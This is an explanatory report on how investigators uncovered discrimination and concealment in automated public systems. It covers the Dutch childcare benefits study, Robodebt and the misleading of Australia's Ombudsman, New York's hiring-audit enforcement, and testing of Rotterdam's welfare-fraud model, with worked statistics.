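Individual files can reveal discrimination. In 2016, the Institute examined a municipality's fraud investigation into a man of Somali origin. The investigator had written that people from the Somali community sometimes claimed Dutch benefits while living in England. The Institute treated this sentence as evidence of direct discrimination and ruled against the municipality.

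Parents in the childcare affair could rarely point to such a sentence. The Institute explained why in a summary of its study, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*. The agency's decision letters did not mention origin. A judge reviewing a decision looked mainly at the written reasons, not at how the agency had chosen whom to check. Some parents obtained their full files, which often showed that a check had found errors but not what had prompted it.

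A parent's file could therefore be accurate and still not show the discrimination. Suppose two mothers each make the same small error on their forms, and the agency checks only the one with a foreign nationality. Her file will correctly record the error and the repayment. The evidence of unequal treatment is in the other mother's file, which contains the same error but no check or repayment.

### How the Institute compared all recipients

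Several dozen parents had complained to the Institute, so in spring 2021 it decided to study the agency's records before judging their cases. It requested data on everyone who received the benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) and 2018 (664,036 people). It chose 2014 because many complaints and earlier reports concerned that year, and 2018 as a control year.

The agency did not record ethnic origin, so the Institute built its groups from other data. It counted people as of foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, held a second nationality besides Dutch, or had immigrated since 1989, judging by when they first appeared in the population register. It counted everyone else as of Dutch origin.

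The Institute's own research team analysed the records at the agency, on the agency's laptops. The agency's data department had assembled the records to the Institute's specifications. The team spent months talking to the agency's policy staff and data analysts to learn what the checks were and which data existed. Experts in statistics and equality law read the draft, and the agency reviewed the code but did not see the conclusions before publication. The Institute controlled the interpretation, but it depended on the agency for the records and for help in understanding them.

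The table shows how often each check or record affected the two groups.

| Check or record | Foreign origin, 2014 | Dutch origin, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 2.69% | 0.33% | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| HOTHOR (high payments) | 2.63% | 0.48% | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| CAF fraud investigations | 1.05% | 0.07% | 16.10 | Programme had ended |
| Check before the final amount | 16.56% | 10.37% | 1.72 | 1.24 |
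| Any of these checks | 21.38% | 11.03% | 2.19 | 1.33 |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | 3.25% | 0.48% | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Entry in the fraud register | 7.82% | 1.59% | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The last two rows are less reliable. Staff recorded the negligence label in free text, so the Institute's search will have missed some cases and wrongly included others. The fraud register also covered other taxes and benefits, and people may have been added to it before or after the year in question.

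### Calculating the ratio

The Institute used odds ratios, which take three steps to calculate. For the risk model in 2014:

1. Out of every 10,000 people of foreign origin, the model selected 269 and left 9,731 alone. The odds of selection were 269 ÷ 9,731, or about 0.0276.
2. Out of every 10,000 people of Dutch origin, it selected 33 and left 9,967 alone. The odds were 33 ÷ 9,967, or about 0.0033.
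3. Dividing the first result by the second gives about 8.4. The Institute got 8.39 from the exact numbers.

A lawyer could calculate this odds ratio in a spreadsheet. Dividing the percentages is simpler and gives 8.2. The two results are close because the model selected few people, but they diverge when selection is common. The Institute wrote that in 2014 the agency selected people of foreign origin for some kind of check 2.19 times as often, but that figure is an odds ratio. Dividing 21.38% by 11.03% gives 1.94. For the check before the final amount, the Institute's study gives 1.6 and 1.19, which are ratios of percentages. The table converts them into odds ratios so that the rows are comparable.

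The Institute illustrated the odds ratios by assuming equal numbers of recipients in each group. Under that assumption, about 94 of every 100 people CAF investigated in 2014 would have been of foreign origin.

A large ratio does not necessarily mean that many people were affected. The risk model selected 236 more people per 10,000 in the foreign-origin group than in the Dutch-origin group. The check before the final amount had a far smaller ratio but a larger difference, 619 people per 10,000. An equality body that looked only for the largest ratio would overlook the check that accounted for more of the extra scrutiny.

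Chance is not a plausible explanation with this many people. The Institute calculated a 95% confidence interval of 7.83 to 8.99 for the model's ratio in 2014, and all the differences it tested were statistically significant.

### What the figures cannot prove

The ratios do not show why the groups fared differently. The Institute roughly tested three possible explanations: the number of children, the applicant's sex and the type of childcare. The gap remained after accounting for each one. Among parents who used only childminders in 2014, for example, the agency checked 19.23% of those of foreign origin and 7.91% of the others.

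But the Institute did not compare people with similar incomes. The government has said that the risk model also selected people on low incomes and single people more often. In an invented example, a model ignores origin and selects 4% of people on low incomes and 0.2% of everyone else. If half of one origin group and a tenth of another have low incomes, the model selects 2.1% of the first group and 0.58% of the second, or 3.6 times as many. Such a gap might still be indirect discrimination, but the agency could try to justify its use of income.

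In the real model, income cannot be the whole explanation, because the AP had found that a foreign nationality raised people's scores. The rule that the AP described applied only to people without Dutch nationality. According to the Institute's figures, the model selected 3.83% of this group in 2014, compared with 1.43% of people with both Dutch and another nationality and 0.33% of people of Dutch origin. Together, the two sources show that something other than the rule must have raised the rate for people with two nationalities.

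The risk model was also only part of the affair. According to Azarkan and Van Rij, it had selected 74,288 people, and by September 2022 the government had recognised 4,477 of them (about 6%) as victims. Some of the others may never have come forward, but an investigation of the algorithm alone would have missed much of the harm from fraud teams, automatic negligence labels and strict repayment rules.

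The Institute's groups were also imperfect, because someone born in the Netherlands to Surinamese parents counted as being of Dutch origin if they had only Dutch nationality. Azarkan, a member of parliament, cited figures from the national statistics office on 10,265 victimised families. In these figures, Surinamese Dutch people were victims 22 times as often as Dutch people without a migration background, and Caribbean Dutch people 32 times as often. Most people in both groups have no second nationality, so the Institute may have underestimated the differences by placing many of them in the comparison group.

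A similar study would be harder today, because the Institute relied partly on the records of second nationality that the AP had found unlawful. The tax authority stopped receiving this information in January 2015, so the Institute had to use the nationalities known at that time even for people who received the benefit in 2018. Deleting data that could be used to discriminate also removes a means of detecting discrimination.

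### From a ratio to a presumption of discrimination

The Institute did not need to know the cause at this stage. Under EU case law, statistics can support a presumption of indirect discrimination if they show a considerable difference between groups, or a smaller one that is persistent and fairly constant over a long period. The Institute found even the 2018 ratio of 3.52 for HOTHOR considerable. It treated the difference in the check before the final amount as smaller but persistent. Two years of data are weak evidence of persistence, although the difference was in the same direction in every subgroup the Institute examined.

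The Institute also had to show that the complaints fell within its powers. For social benefits, Dutch equality law covers only race discrimination, which includes discrimination by ethnic origin. The AP had concluded that the agency discriminated by nationality, not race. The Institute disagreed, relying partly on a European Court of Human Rights judgment about Danish rules that disadvantaged people of foreign ethnic origin. If it had accepted the AP's view, it could not have ruled on the parents' complaints, however large the ratios were.

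The burden of proof then shifted to the agency, as in the Meta and exam software cases. The agency had to show in each case that the difference had nothing to do with origin, or that its methods had a legitimate aim, were necessary and did not cause disproportionate harm. Nextens reported that the cabinet had wanted to avoid having to do this for every complaint.

### What happened to the complaints

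By November 2022, seventy people had asked the Institute for a ruling, and it began considering their cases that December. Two years later, it had published six rulings, according to Heite and Achahbar's *Vragen van het lid Heite* (2024), another set of parliamentary questions and answers. It found indirect discrimination in all six cases and direct discrimination in none. The agency had not proved that fighting fraud required such drastic means. By the sixth case, the agency no longer disputed the claim of indirect discrimination.

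The Institute accepted that the agency had used neutral criteria in these parents' cases and that their origin had played no part, so the parents would probably have lost without the comparison of all recipients. The AP's finding about the risk model does not contradict the Institute's view of these cases, because the agency had many other ways of selecting people.

The rulings brought the parents recognition but not necessarily more money. The agency promised to accept the rulings and offered to pay the complainants' legal and travel costs. Most of the complainants had already received compensation through a separate government scheme, which did not require a ruling from the Institute, and the government said it would consider any further payment case by case.

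### Did the Institute overreach?

The government replied to the study in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a letter to parliament. That May, four months before the study appeared, it had acknowledged institutional racism in the agency's checks. But it doubted whether the Institute had sufficiently considered the make-up of the population receiving benefits. That objection would be fair against a claim about causes, but the Institute had made none. The government also said that the agency could not reproduce the analysis because it had no data on ethnicity or origin. This is less convincing, since the tax authority had supplied the data from which the Institute built its groups, and the agency had reviewed the code.

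In *Dit College moet ophouden voor rechter te spelen* ("This Institute must stop playing judge", 2022), the columnist Paul Verburgt objected to the Institute judging complaints at all. Its members do research and give advice, and most also take turns judging complaints. Nobody can appeal against their rulings, which publicly name the accused organisation. Verburgt pointed out that all the members except the chair were lawyers, and argued that victims gained little from a ruling that could not award compensation. He did not dispute that the agency had treated parents unjustly, and suggested that the Institute should finish these cases before giving up its judicial role.

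His concern about fairness is partly justified here. The Institute produced the statistics that created the presumption and then decided whether the agency had rebutted it. The problem is smaller because the agency could present a defence in every case and the rulings did not bind it. But an independent statistician's review of the full study, published alongside it, would have made the process easier to defend.

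The Institute later extended the presumption to complaints about other years, people with foreign-sounding surnames and parents of a child of non-Dutch origin. Heite and Achahbar discuss the accusation that the Institute had stretched the definition of indirect discrimination. Achahbar, the responsible minister, replied that the Institute had widened only the group that benefited from the reversed burden of proof. Extending the presumption to neighbouring years seems reasonable if the agency's methods were the same. The case for including surnames is weaker, because the study contained no data on them.

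### Why every finding came late

| Body | Investigation prompted or opened | Findings published | Time since the 232 families lost their benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ombudsman | February 2016 | August 2017 | Almost 3 years |
| Data protection authority | April 2019 | July 2020 | Almost 6 years |
| Netherlands Institute for Human Rights | December 2020 | September 2022 | 8 years |

Even the Ombudsman's report came too late to prevent parents from losing benefits. Those who won their objections between 2015 and 2017 still could not recover the benefit for the last four months of 2014. By the time the Institute published its study, the agency had ended CAF and stopped using the risk model, the courts had allowed more lenient repayment decisions, and the cabinet had resigned over the affair.

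The investigations took between 15 and 21 months each. For the AP and the Institute, most of the delay came before they started. The Institute acknowledged in its plan *Vooroordelen Voorbij* that victims had not approached it until a minister publicly invited them to complain, and that it needed to find out why. One likely reason is that the letters victims received gave no hint of discrimination.

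In principle, the Institute could have run its calculation for the risk model in 2015, since it needed only a list of the people the model had selected in 2014, a list of all recipients, and their nationality and registration dates. But the Institute would have needed a reason to ask, and the agency's resistance to the AP in 2019 suggests that it might not have handed over the data as readily before the scandal as it did afterwards.

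## How far can the file be trusted?

The organisation under scrutiny usually writes the file and chooses which parts to send. In the Dutch benefits affair, the data protection authority noticed that the tax authority was misleading it. But Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, learned only years later how much two departments had concealed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman's office published a fairly reassuring report on Robodebt, an automated debt scheme that turned out to be unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, devoted five of its 57 recommendations to the Ombudsman.

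### How averaging produced false debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on what they earned. The tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Department of Human Services spread each person's annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove it wrong. Anyone who could not do so received a demand for repayment.

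In an invented example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly claims the full benefit. She then finds a job, earns $1,000 a fortnight for the other 13 and claims nothing. Her annual earnings are $13,000, or $500 a fortnight on average.

| While she was out of work | What happened | What averaging assumed |
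|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $300 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $200 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,600 |

She owes nothing, but she would have to find her payslips to avoid a bill for $2,600. Some of the real demands concerned earnings from as far back as 2010–11. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on income support have earnings that vary.

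Robodebt was simple automation without machine learning. A caseworker could repeat the whole calculation by hand, so the system's complexity does not explain why the Ombudsman's office failed. This simple system still led the government to wrongly recover more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023).

### The warning from 2014

Human Services collected the debts, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy behind them. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that using averages to calculate benefits might not be consistent with the law. Human Services mentioned in a February 2015 briefing for ministers that Social Services thought "legislative change" would be necessary.

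The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, then intentionally misled Social Services. He told its officials that a "revised proposal" did not involve averaging, and had a colleague make cosmetic changes so that the text looked different. The paper that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle.

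Social Services had therefore dropped its objection partly because of a false account. Even an honest official searching its records two years later would have struggled to work out why it had done so.

### How Social Services answered the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office opened an investigation on its own initiative on 10 January 2017, after many complaints. It requested documents, including legal advice, under section 8 of the Ombudsman Act (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman Gives Evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2023).

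A section 8 request carries no penalty for an incomplete answer. The office could have issued a formal notice, which does carry penalties, but never did, according to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's report on later reforms, *Introduction and key issues*. The Royal Commission suggested that the office had assumed public servants would cooperate in good faith.

A few days into the investigation, Social Services asked one of its lawyers whether it could lawfully use averaging as a "last resort". She replied briefly that it could, but noted that she did not know what data the department was using or for what period. She later told the Royal Commission that a colleague had made clear the department needed a legal justification. The Commission concluded that her advice was wrong and that pressure on her had influenced it. The department already had unfavourable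 advice from before the scheme began.

| Date in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 February | The Ombudsman's office asks Social Services for any legal advice on averaging, past or present |
| 21–22 February | Two of the department's lawyers say that the 2014 advice falls within the request |
| 23 February | Social Services sends only the new advice |
| 24 February | The Ombudsman's office quotes the 2015 briefing and asks for the earlier advice |
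| 1 March | Social Services sends both, with a misleading explanation of why they differ |
| 10 April | The Ombudsman publishes the report |

The Ombudsman's office spotted the gap within a day because Human Services had already given it the 2015 briefing. Louise Macleod, a senior official in the office, could see on page 10 that Social Services had provided earlier advice. Comparing documents from the two departments took no technical skill, and it worked better than anything else the office tried.

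The office was less successful with the explanation that came with the 2014 advice. According to an early draft, it was "unclear" whether Social Services had misunderstood the original proposal or Human Services had changed it. A senior official commented that both had happened. The next draft stated as fact that Human Services had taken the concerns into account and adjusted the process. The official responsible for the draft later said that he had no personal knowledge of these events and did not think his team did either.

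The Ombudsman's office saw only the confident final version. It had also asked for notes and emails related to the 2014 advice, but the Royal Commission found that Social Services deliberately withheld them. They would have included the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the lawyers had been considering essentially the scheme the government later introduced.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary who had approved both replies, intentionally misled or attempted to mislead the Ombudsman. It cited misleading statements and the omission of the 2014 advice from the first reply, and classed her conduct as serious corruption. The Royal Commission had also found that a second official, Catherine Halbert, knowingly misled the Ombudsman, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission did not find her conduct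 corrupt.

### The doubts and the report

The Ombudsman's staff did have doubts, and they arrived at the right questions by reading the documents. In early February they pointed out that the legal advice from Human Services assumed a person was making each decision and did not deal with a fully automated process. Later that month they asked what authority the department had to average people's income.

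Meanwhile, officials at Human Services were trying to shape the report. When the Ombudsman's office sent an outline for comment, one official saw "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". He expected investigators short of time to copy and paste the department's wording. Another hoped to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) reports that Jason McNamara, a former senior official, readily admitted to the Royal Commission that he had been trying to influence the Ombudsman.

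Letting an organisation comment on a draft is fair, and the officials did complain about what they regarded as factual errors. Their emails show which passages they wanted to remove, but not how far the investigators gave in. Still, according to The Canberra Times, the finished report left out concerns about whether averaging was legal. The Royal Commission thought that doubts about the scheme's lawfulness should have been obvious to Richard Glenn, then acting Ombudsman.

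The report identified several flaws but said that the debts were accurate, based on the information the department had at the time. In this sense, even the $2,600 debt in the example is accurate, because the department would have subtracted correctly from the only income figure it had. The report added that the system could calculate a debt accurately if people supplied their own earnings records, but someone who threw away her payslips years ago may not have them.

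The Royal Commission said that the report's silence and lack of clarity gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". Human Services had paused the scheme in January 2017 and resumed it after the report. It continued until after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money.

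Better evidence was already available. On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report came out, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, had ruled that an average could not establish that a debt existed. He cited weak evidence and "simple mathematics". Lawyers at Human Services found no error of law in his decision and advised against an appeal. By mid-April the department was compiling a list of ten cases in which the tribunal had overturned debts from the online system, although not all for the same reason.

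The Ombudsman's office could have asked Human Services how many cases it had lost at the tribunal and why. The Royal Commission later recommended publishing important first-level tribunal decisions on social security where the public could easily find them, so that investigators would not have to rely on the losing party to disclose them.

### Would a data scientist have helped?

A data scientist who examined the software would probably have found that it worked as designed. The Ombudsman's staff had checked the system's business rules and reached much the same conclusion. The problem was the design, and the main question was whether it was lawful.

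Someone used to working with data might have been more sceptical of the claim that averaging was a "last resort". Human Services could manually investigate fewer than 30,000 people a year, but planned about 867,000 "interventions" over three years. In the early months of the pilot programme, 60% of people did not respond, and the department based their debts on the tax data. If the same share had not responded across all the planned interventions, the department would have used averaging to settle about 520,000 cases, which is hardly a last resort. A caseworker could do this calculation too, but may be less likely to think of asking for the figures.

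A data scientist could also have compared a few hundred debts based on averages with payslips. A high error rate would have made it very difficult to call the debts accurate. But the department could have replied that people had been given a chance to correct the figures. An error rate alone would not have shown whether the law allowed the department to treat their silence as proof.

An independent lawyer could have answered that question. The Royal Commission criticised the decision not to obtain or recommend external legal advice as a failure to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation".

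Although some documents were missing, the Ombudsman's office did have the 2015 briefing, which Human Services gave it on 20 January 2017. According to the Royal Commission, the briefing recognised that averaging would need new legislation and was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income. It also linked averaging to the plan for hundreds of thousands of interventions. The office could have published a much tougher report with what it had, so the departments' lack of candour explains only part of the failure.

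AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023), a commentary on Australian public law, also argues that bodies such as the Ombudsman were not independent enough to scrutinise the government adequately. It notes that the Ombudsman had explicit legal power to investigate. In this case, outside legal advice and more resolve would have helped more than technical staff. That might not be true of a machine-learning system, whose calculations nobody can redo by hand. The Royal Commission recommended that the government make algorithms available to independent experts and consider setting up a body to audit the technical side of automated decisions.

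### A duty to help the Ombudsman

In February 2025, the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) put two of the Royal Commission's recommendations into law. Agency heads and their staff now have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman with preliminary inquiries, full investigations and checks on whether an agency has followed a recommendation.

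The reform also makes it easier for investigators to search records themselves. According to the Senate committee's report on the bill, the Ombudsman's staff could already enter an agency's premises and inspect documents. The bill extended this power to other records, including electronic ones, and allowed staff to copy them and to search remotely. An agency that fails to provide reasonable facilities and assistance commits an offence.

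An agency can refuse the Ombudsman remote access for security reasons, although investigators can then view the records in person. The Attorney-General can also block disclosure of specific information on public interest grounds. The government expected agencies to partition their systems so that the Ombudsman could reach only relevant material. Iain Anderson, the current Ombudsman, responded that Robodebt had shown why his office, not the agency, must decide what is relevant.

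Civil Liberties Australia called the changes "piecemeal" and complained that nothing guaranteed a tough Ombudsman. Professor Matthew Groves disagreed, describing the bill as a small and sensible part of wider reforms. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks the measures should be enough to prevent a repeat of this kind of misconduct, which seems a little optimistic. In 2017 the Ombudsman's office could already issue formal notices and enter premises, but it relied on polite requests. Anderson has said he will use his full powers where necessary, which may matter as much as the new law.

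### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use an automated tool to screen job applicants to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. Officials can therefore read the summary without having to request it from the employer. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these rules, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

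In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems when they checked the same companies.

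*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the state auditors' findings concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who carried them out, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results. A caseworker can check some of these without technical skill, such as whether a summary is on a company's website or whether the bias auditor has a financial interest in the software. Judging whether the bias auditor used suitable data is harder.

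The city department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could have consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation on the harder questions. It used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. The Comptroller recommended that the department work with the technology office more often, interview people and ask for demonstrations of the software. The department agreed to do all three.

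This is good evidence that officials can have complete access to a document and still miss most of what is wrong with it. It is weaker evidence for the value of specialists, because the comparison does not show how many of the extra problems a non-specialist with the workbook would have found. The 17 problems are also only potential violations, and the department declined to commit to investigating them fully. But even if half of them were harmless, its reviewers would have missed most of the actual violations.

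The department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But its complaints system could hardly have produced such evidence. When the auditors phoned the city's hotline to report problems with hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The 32 companies had at least published something. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites research by Groves and colleagues that found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months, in a city with a vast number of employers. It also notes that employers decide whether the law applies to them.

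Employers have some room to argue that New York City's AI audit law does not apply to them, since it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. A lawyer quoted in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* said that several clients had put their audits aside because they believed people were still sufficiently involved in their decisions. When a document is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, uses it lightly or is breaking the law. The same problem arises with providers who exempt their own systems under the EU's AI Act.

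Even the published figures may not be comparable. Cen and Alur point out that the rules do not specify how an auditor should access the software, or whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process. Suppose a program recommends equal shares of men and women, but managers then reject most of the women. An honest audit of the program would produce an impact ratio of 1.0, while an equally honest audit of the whole process would reveal a serious problem.

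Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected and analysed audits under the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list data reliability among the issues that need attention. They work for a firm that developed software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest in the subject but also experience of the practical difficulties.

### Ways to check a file

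A body that suspects a file is incomplete can start by making its request enforceable. In Australia, knowingly giving a government body misleading information is punishable by up to 12 months in prison. At the time of the Robodebt investigation, dishonestly influencing a public official was punishable by up to five years. Nobody was prosecuted for misleading the Ombudsman, because key admissions to the anti-corruption investigation were not admissible in a criminal court. The threat of a penalty is therefore more useful before an organisation replies than years afterwards. A formal notice may make a friendly relationship more awkward, but a body could limit the notice to a few essential documents, such as legal advice and test results, and ask informally for the rest.

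Sworn statements make a named person responsible for an answer, but they do not guarantee that it is true. Withnell told the Royal Commission that Human Services had abandoned averaging before the scheme began. He later told the anti-corruption investigation that he had expected staff to use it only as a last resort. The investigators rejected both accounts, partly because the planned number of interventions made no sense without automatic averaging.

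A statement is easier to check if it covers how the organisation found its documents as well as what they contain. An equality body could ask who searched, where they looked, what they chose to leave out, and which parts of any explanation the writer knows at first hand. An honest answer to that last question would have discredited Social Services' confident history of the scheme.

Complaints can be an independent check, because the organisation does not write them. The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023) reported that Macleod told the Royal Commission a rise in complaints is always a red flag. An investigator could take 50 complaints that include payslips, calculate each debt by hand and compare the results with the department's demands. The sample would not give a reliable error rate, since people with wrong debts are more likely to complain,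 but even a few clear errors of the same kind would show a fault in the method. Checking dates is also simple, and the Dutch National Ombudsman did this in 2017 by comparing the benefits agency's decisions with its letters.

People inside an organisation may know what is missing. By 28 February 2017, the lawyer who had identified the 2014 advice at Social Services knew that the department had decided not to send it. She argued in writing that it fell within the request, but the decision was not hers. With a confidential way to tell the Ombudsman, she could have exposed the omission immediately. The new Australian duty to assist applies to individual public servants, which should make it easier for someone in her position to insist on disclosure. Private employers' staff have no such duty under this law, so an equality body investigating a company may depend on former employees who are willing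 to talk.

Finally, investigators can visit the agency. In 2017 the Ombudsman's office planned to place some of its staff alongside the auditors at Human Services, but the most important advice had come from a different department. Working on site is also much less useful than having the right to search the agency's records. The official who oversees Australia's tax authorities told the Senate committee that there can be documents her office does not request because it does not know they exist.

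Investigators can also use a visit to watch the system at work. A caseworker looking into Robodebt could have asked an official to enter the details of a woman who was out of work for half the year and earned $13,000 in the other half, but leave out her payslips. If the system then produced a debt of $2,600, the official would have had to explain what the debt was for.

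## What does testing find that documents miss?

Outsiders have examined welfare-fraud software in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Sweden, both by reviewing documents and by running tests or analysing outcome data. The document reviews raised sensible warnings, but only the tests and data showed which groups the software disadvantaged and by how much. In Amsterdam, even a careful test before the launch failed to predict the bias that appeared in live use.

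### What Rotterdam's auditors found on paper

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a machine-learning model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. According to Braun, Constantaras and colleagues in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients in an average year. Some had to show bank statements, and investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

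The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reviewed this system in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). The auditors found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms and that nobody had overall responsibility for them. Outsiders could not trace the ethical choices behind the fraud model, and people the city called in could not tell what part the model had played. The auditors also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The city accepted all six of their recommendations.

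The warning about literacy was useful, and a lawyer with a list of the model's inputs could have made it. But the auditors reported only that bias was possible. According to a government answer to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch official gazette, the city said it had examined its inputs for discrimination, but the audit office found that it had not recorded those checks well enough. A reviewer who relies on records can therefore conclude little about them.

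Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. A WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes this to the auditors' findings. The city told Braun and colleagues that its own assessments had found bias, which it could not remove even after changing the selection of inputs four times. Both explanations may be true. Either way, the city stopped before any outsider had tested the model, so the paper review may have protected more people than the later test did.

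### What the journalists found by running the model

WIRED and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published their test of the model in March 2023. They had spent almost two years obtaining the material through freedom-of-information requests and negotiations. Rotterdam gave them the source code, the list of inputs, internal evaluations and the model itself. It refused to release the training data, but it sent a web page of charts whose code accidentally included that data, without names or other direct identifiers.

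The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions in which each answer determined the next question. Nobody could predict how a mother of two would score by reading up to 4,500 questions, so the journalists ran the model.

They tested each input in two ways. For sex, they first compared the scores of the real women and men in the training data. They then made two copies of the data, listing everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Only the input for sex differed between the copies, so it caused any difference in the scores. They counted people as flagged if their scores fell within the range of the top 10%.

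| Group | Result in the real records | Result in copies that differed only in this respect |
|---|---|---|
| People who had not passed the Dutch-language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| People with poor Dutch, across all the inputs for proficiency | – | 2.22 times as likely |
| Parents | 1.7 times their share of the data | 1.09 times, for parents of one child |
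| Women | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Almost 0.02 higher |

The two columns measure different things, and an equality body would want both. The model put parents in the high-risk group far more often than other people, but mostly because of other things parents tend to have in common, such as past relationships. Being a woman, in contrast, raised the score in itself, but other differences between the sexes partly hid this. In an artificial dataset the journalists built to resemble the real one, the model flagged men slightly more often overall, even though changing a man to a woman in the data still raised the score. Someone who had only those totals could have concluded that the model did not disadvantage women.

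The test confirmed the auditors' suspicion about language and measured the effect. The legal argument did not depend on that measurement, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had already concluded that selecting people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination by origin. The test was more useful for finding problems that the audit office's summary does not mention. Age had more influence than any other input, and young people scored highest. The model was more than twice as likely to flag people with money problems as people without them. The journalists also combined several characteristics and found that the model flagged a migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

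Some of the most damaging findings needed very little technical skill. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880, so the model judged young people on very little data. A caseworker with the data could have counted them. The source code also contained a script for checking whether certain groups were over-represented among the high scores. The city confirmed that it had not used the script, but a reader who found it in the file might easily have taken it as proof that the city had checked.

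The journalists acknowledged weaknesses in their test. They did not know which people in the data had broken the rules, so they could not say whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients, so scores in the data were higher than in the city as a whole. WIRED's main article concluded that the system "discriminates based on ethnicity and gender". The claim about ethnicity goes somewhat further than the experiment, which changed people's language and neighbourhood as the closest available substitutes. Rotterdam nevertheless accepted the overall findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

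### Three ways to test a system

The altered copies in Rotterdam were a very large paired test, the same method as submitting a CV with and without a career break. Researchers have long used this method to study discrimination by people, sending employers matching CVs under different names. Paired testing requires more knowledge of the subject than of software. Someone who removes a two-year career break from a CV has to put something in its place, and if that is two more years of work, the two versions also differ in experience. A caseworker who has read hundreds of complaints may well be better than an engineer at writing realistic pairs.

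Black-box querying with many varied inputs can also reveal patterns that nobody suspected. It usually takes someone who can write a script, clean the data and choose a suitable statistical method. One exception was Global Witness's experiment with Facebook's job advertisements, where Facebook's own tool did the counting. The tester also needs permission to send a large number of inputs, which companies often refuse.

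The skill needed for white-box analysis depends on the kind of system. In a score that adds up points, like the Finnish credit score, a lawyer can read the points for each characteristic directly. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets an analyst see how much each input contributes to a score. A caseworker could follow a chart of these contributions with some help. Rotterdam's model, made up of 500 decision trees, required a data scientist who could run it and understood how it had learned.

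### How many cases does a test need?

A gap between two groups may be due to chance if the groups are small. In the earlier example, CV-screening software shortlisted 20% of men and 16% of women. Statisticians commonly design a test to have a 5% chance of reporting a gap where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. Calculating how many people such a test needs takes three steps.

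1. Multiply each group's rate by the share of that group who were not shortlisted, and add the results: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.2944.
2. Divide by the square of the gap: 0.2944 ÷ 0.04² = 184.
3. Multiply by 7.85, which represents the chosen error rates (it is the square of 1.96 + 0.84). The result is about 1,450 people in each group.

Detecting a large gap takes far fewer people. For the women with career breaks, whose rate was 8%, about 130 people per group would be enough. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. Telling 20% from 18% takes about 6,000 people per group.

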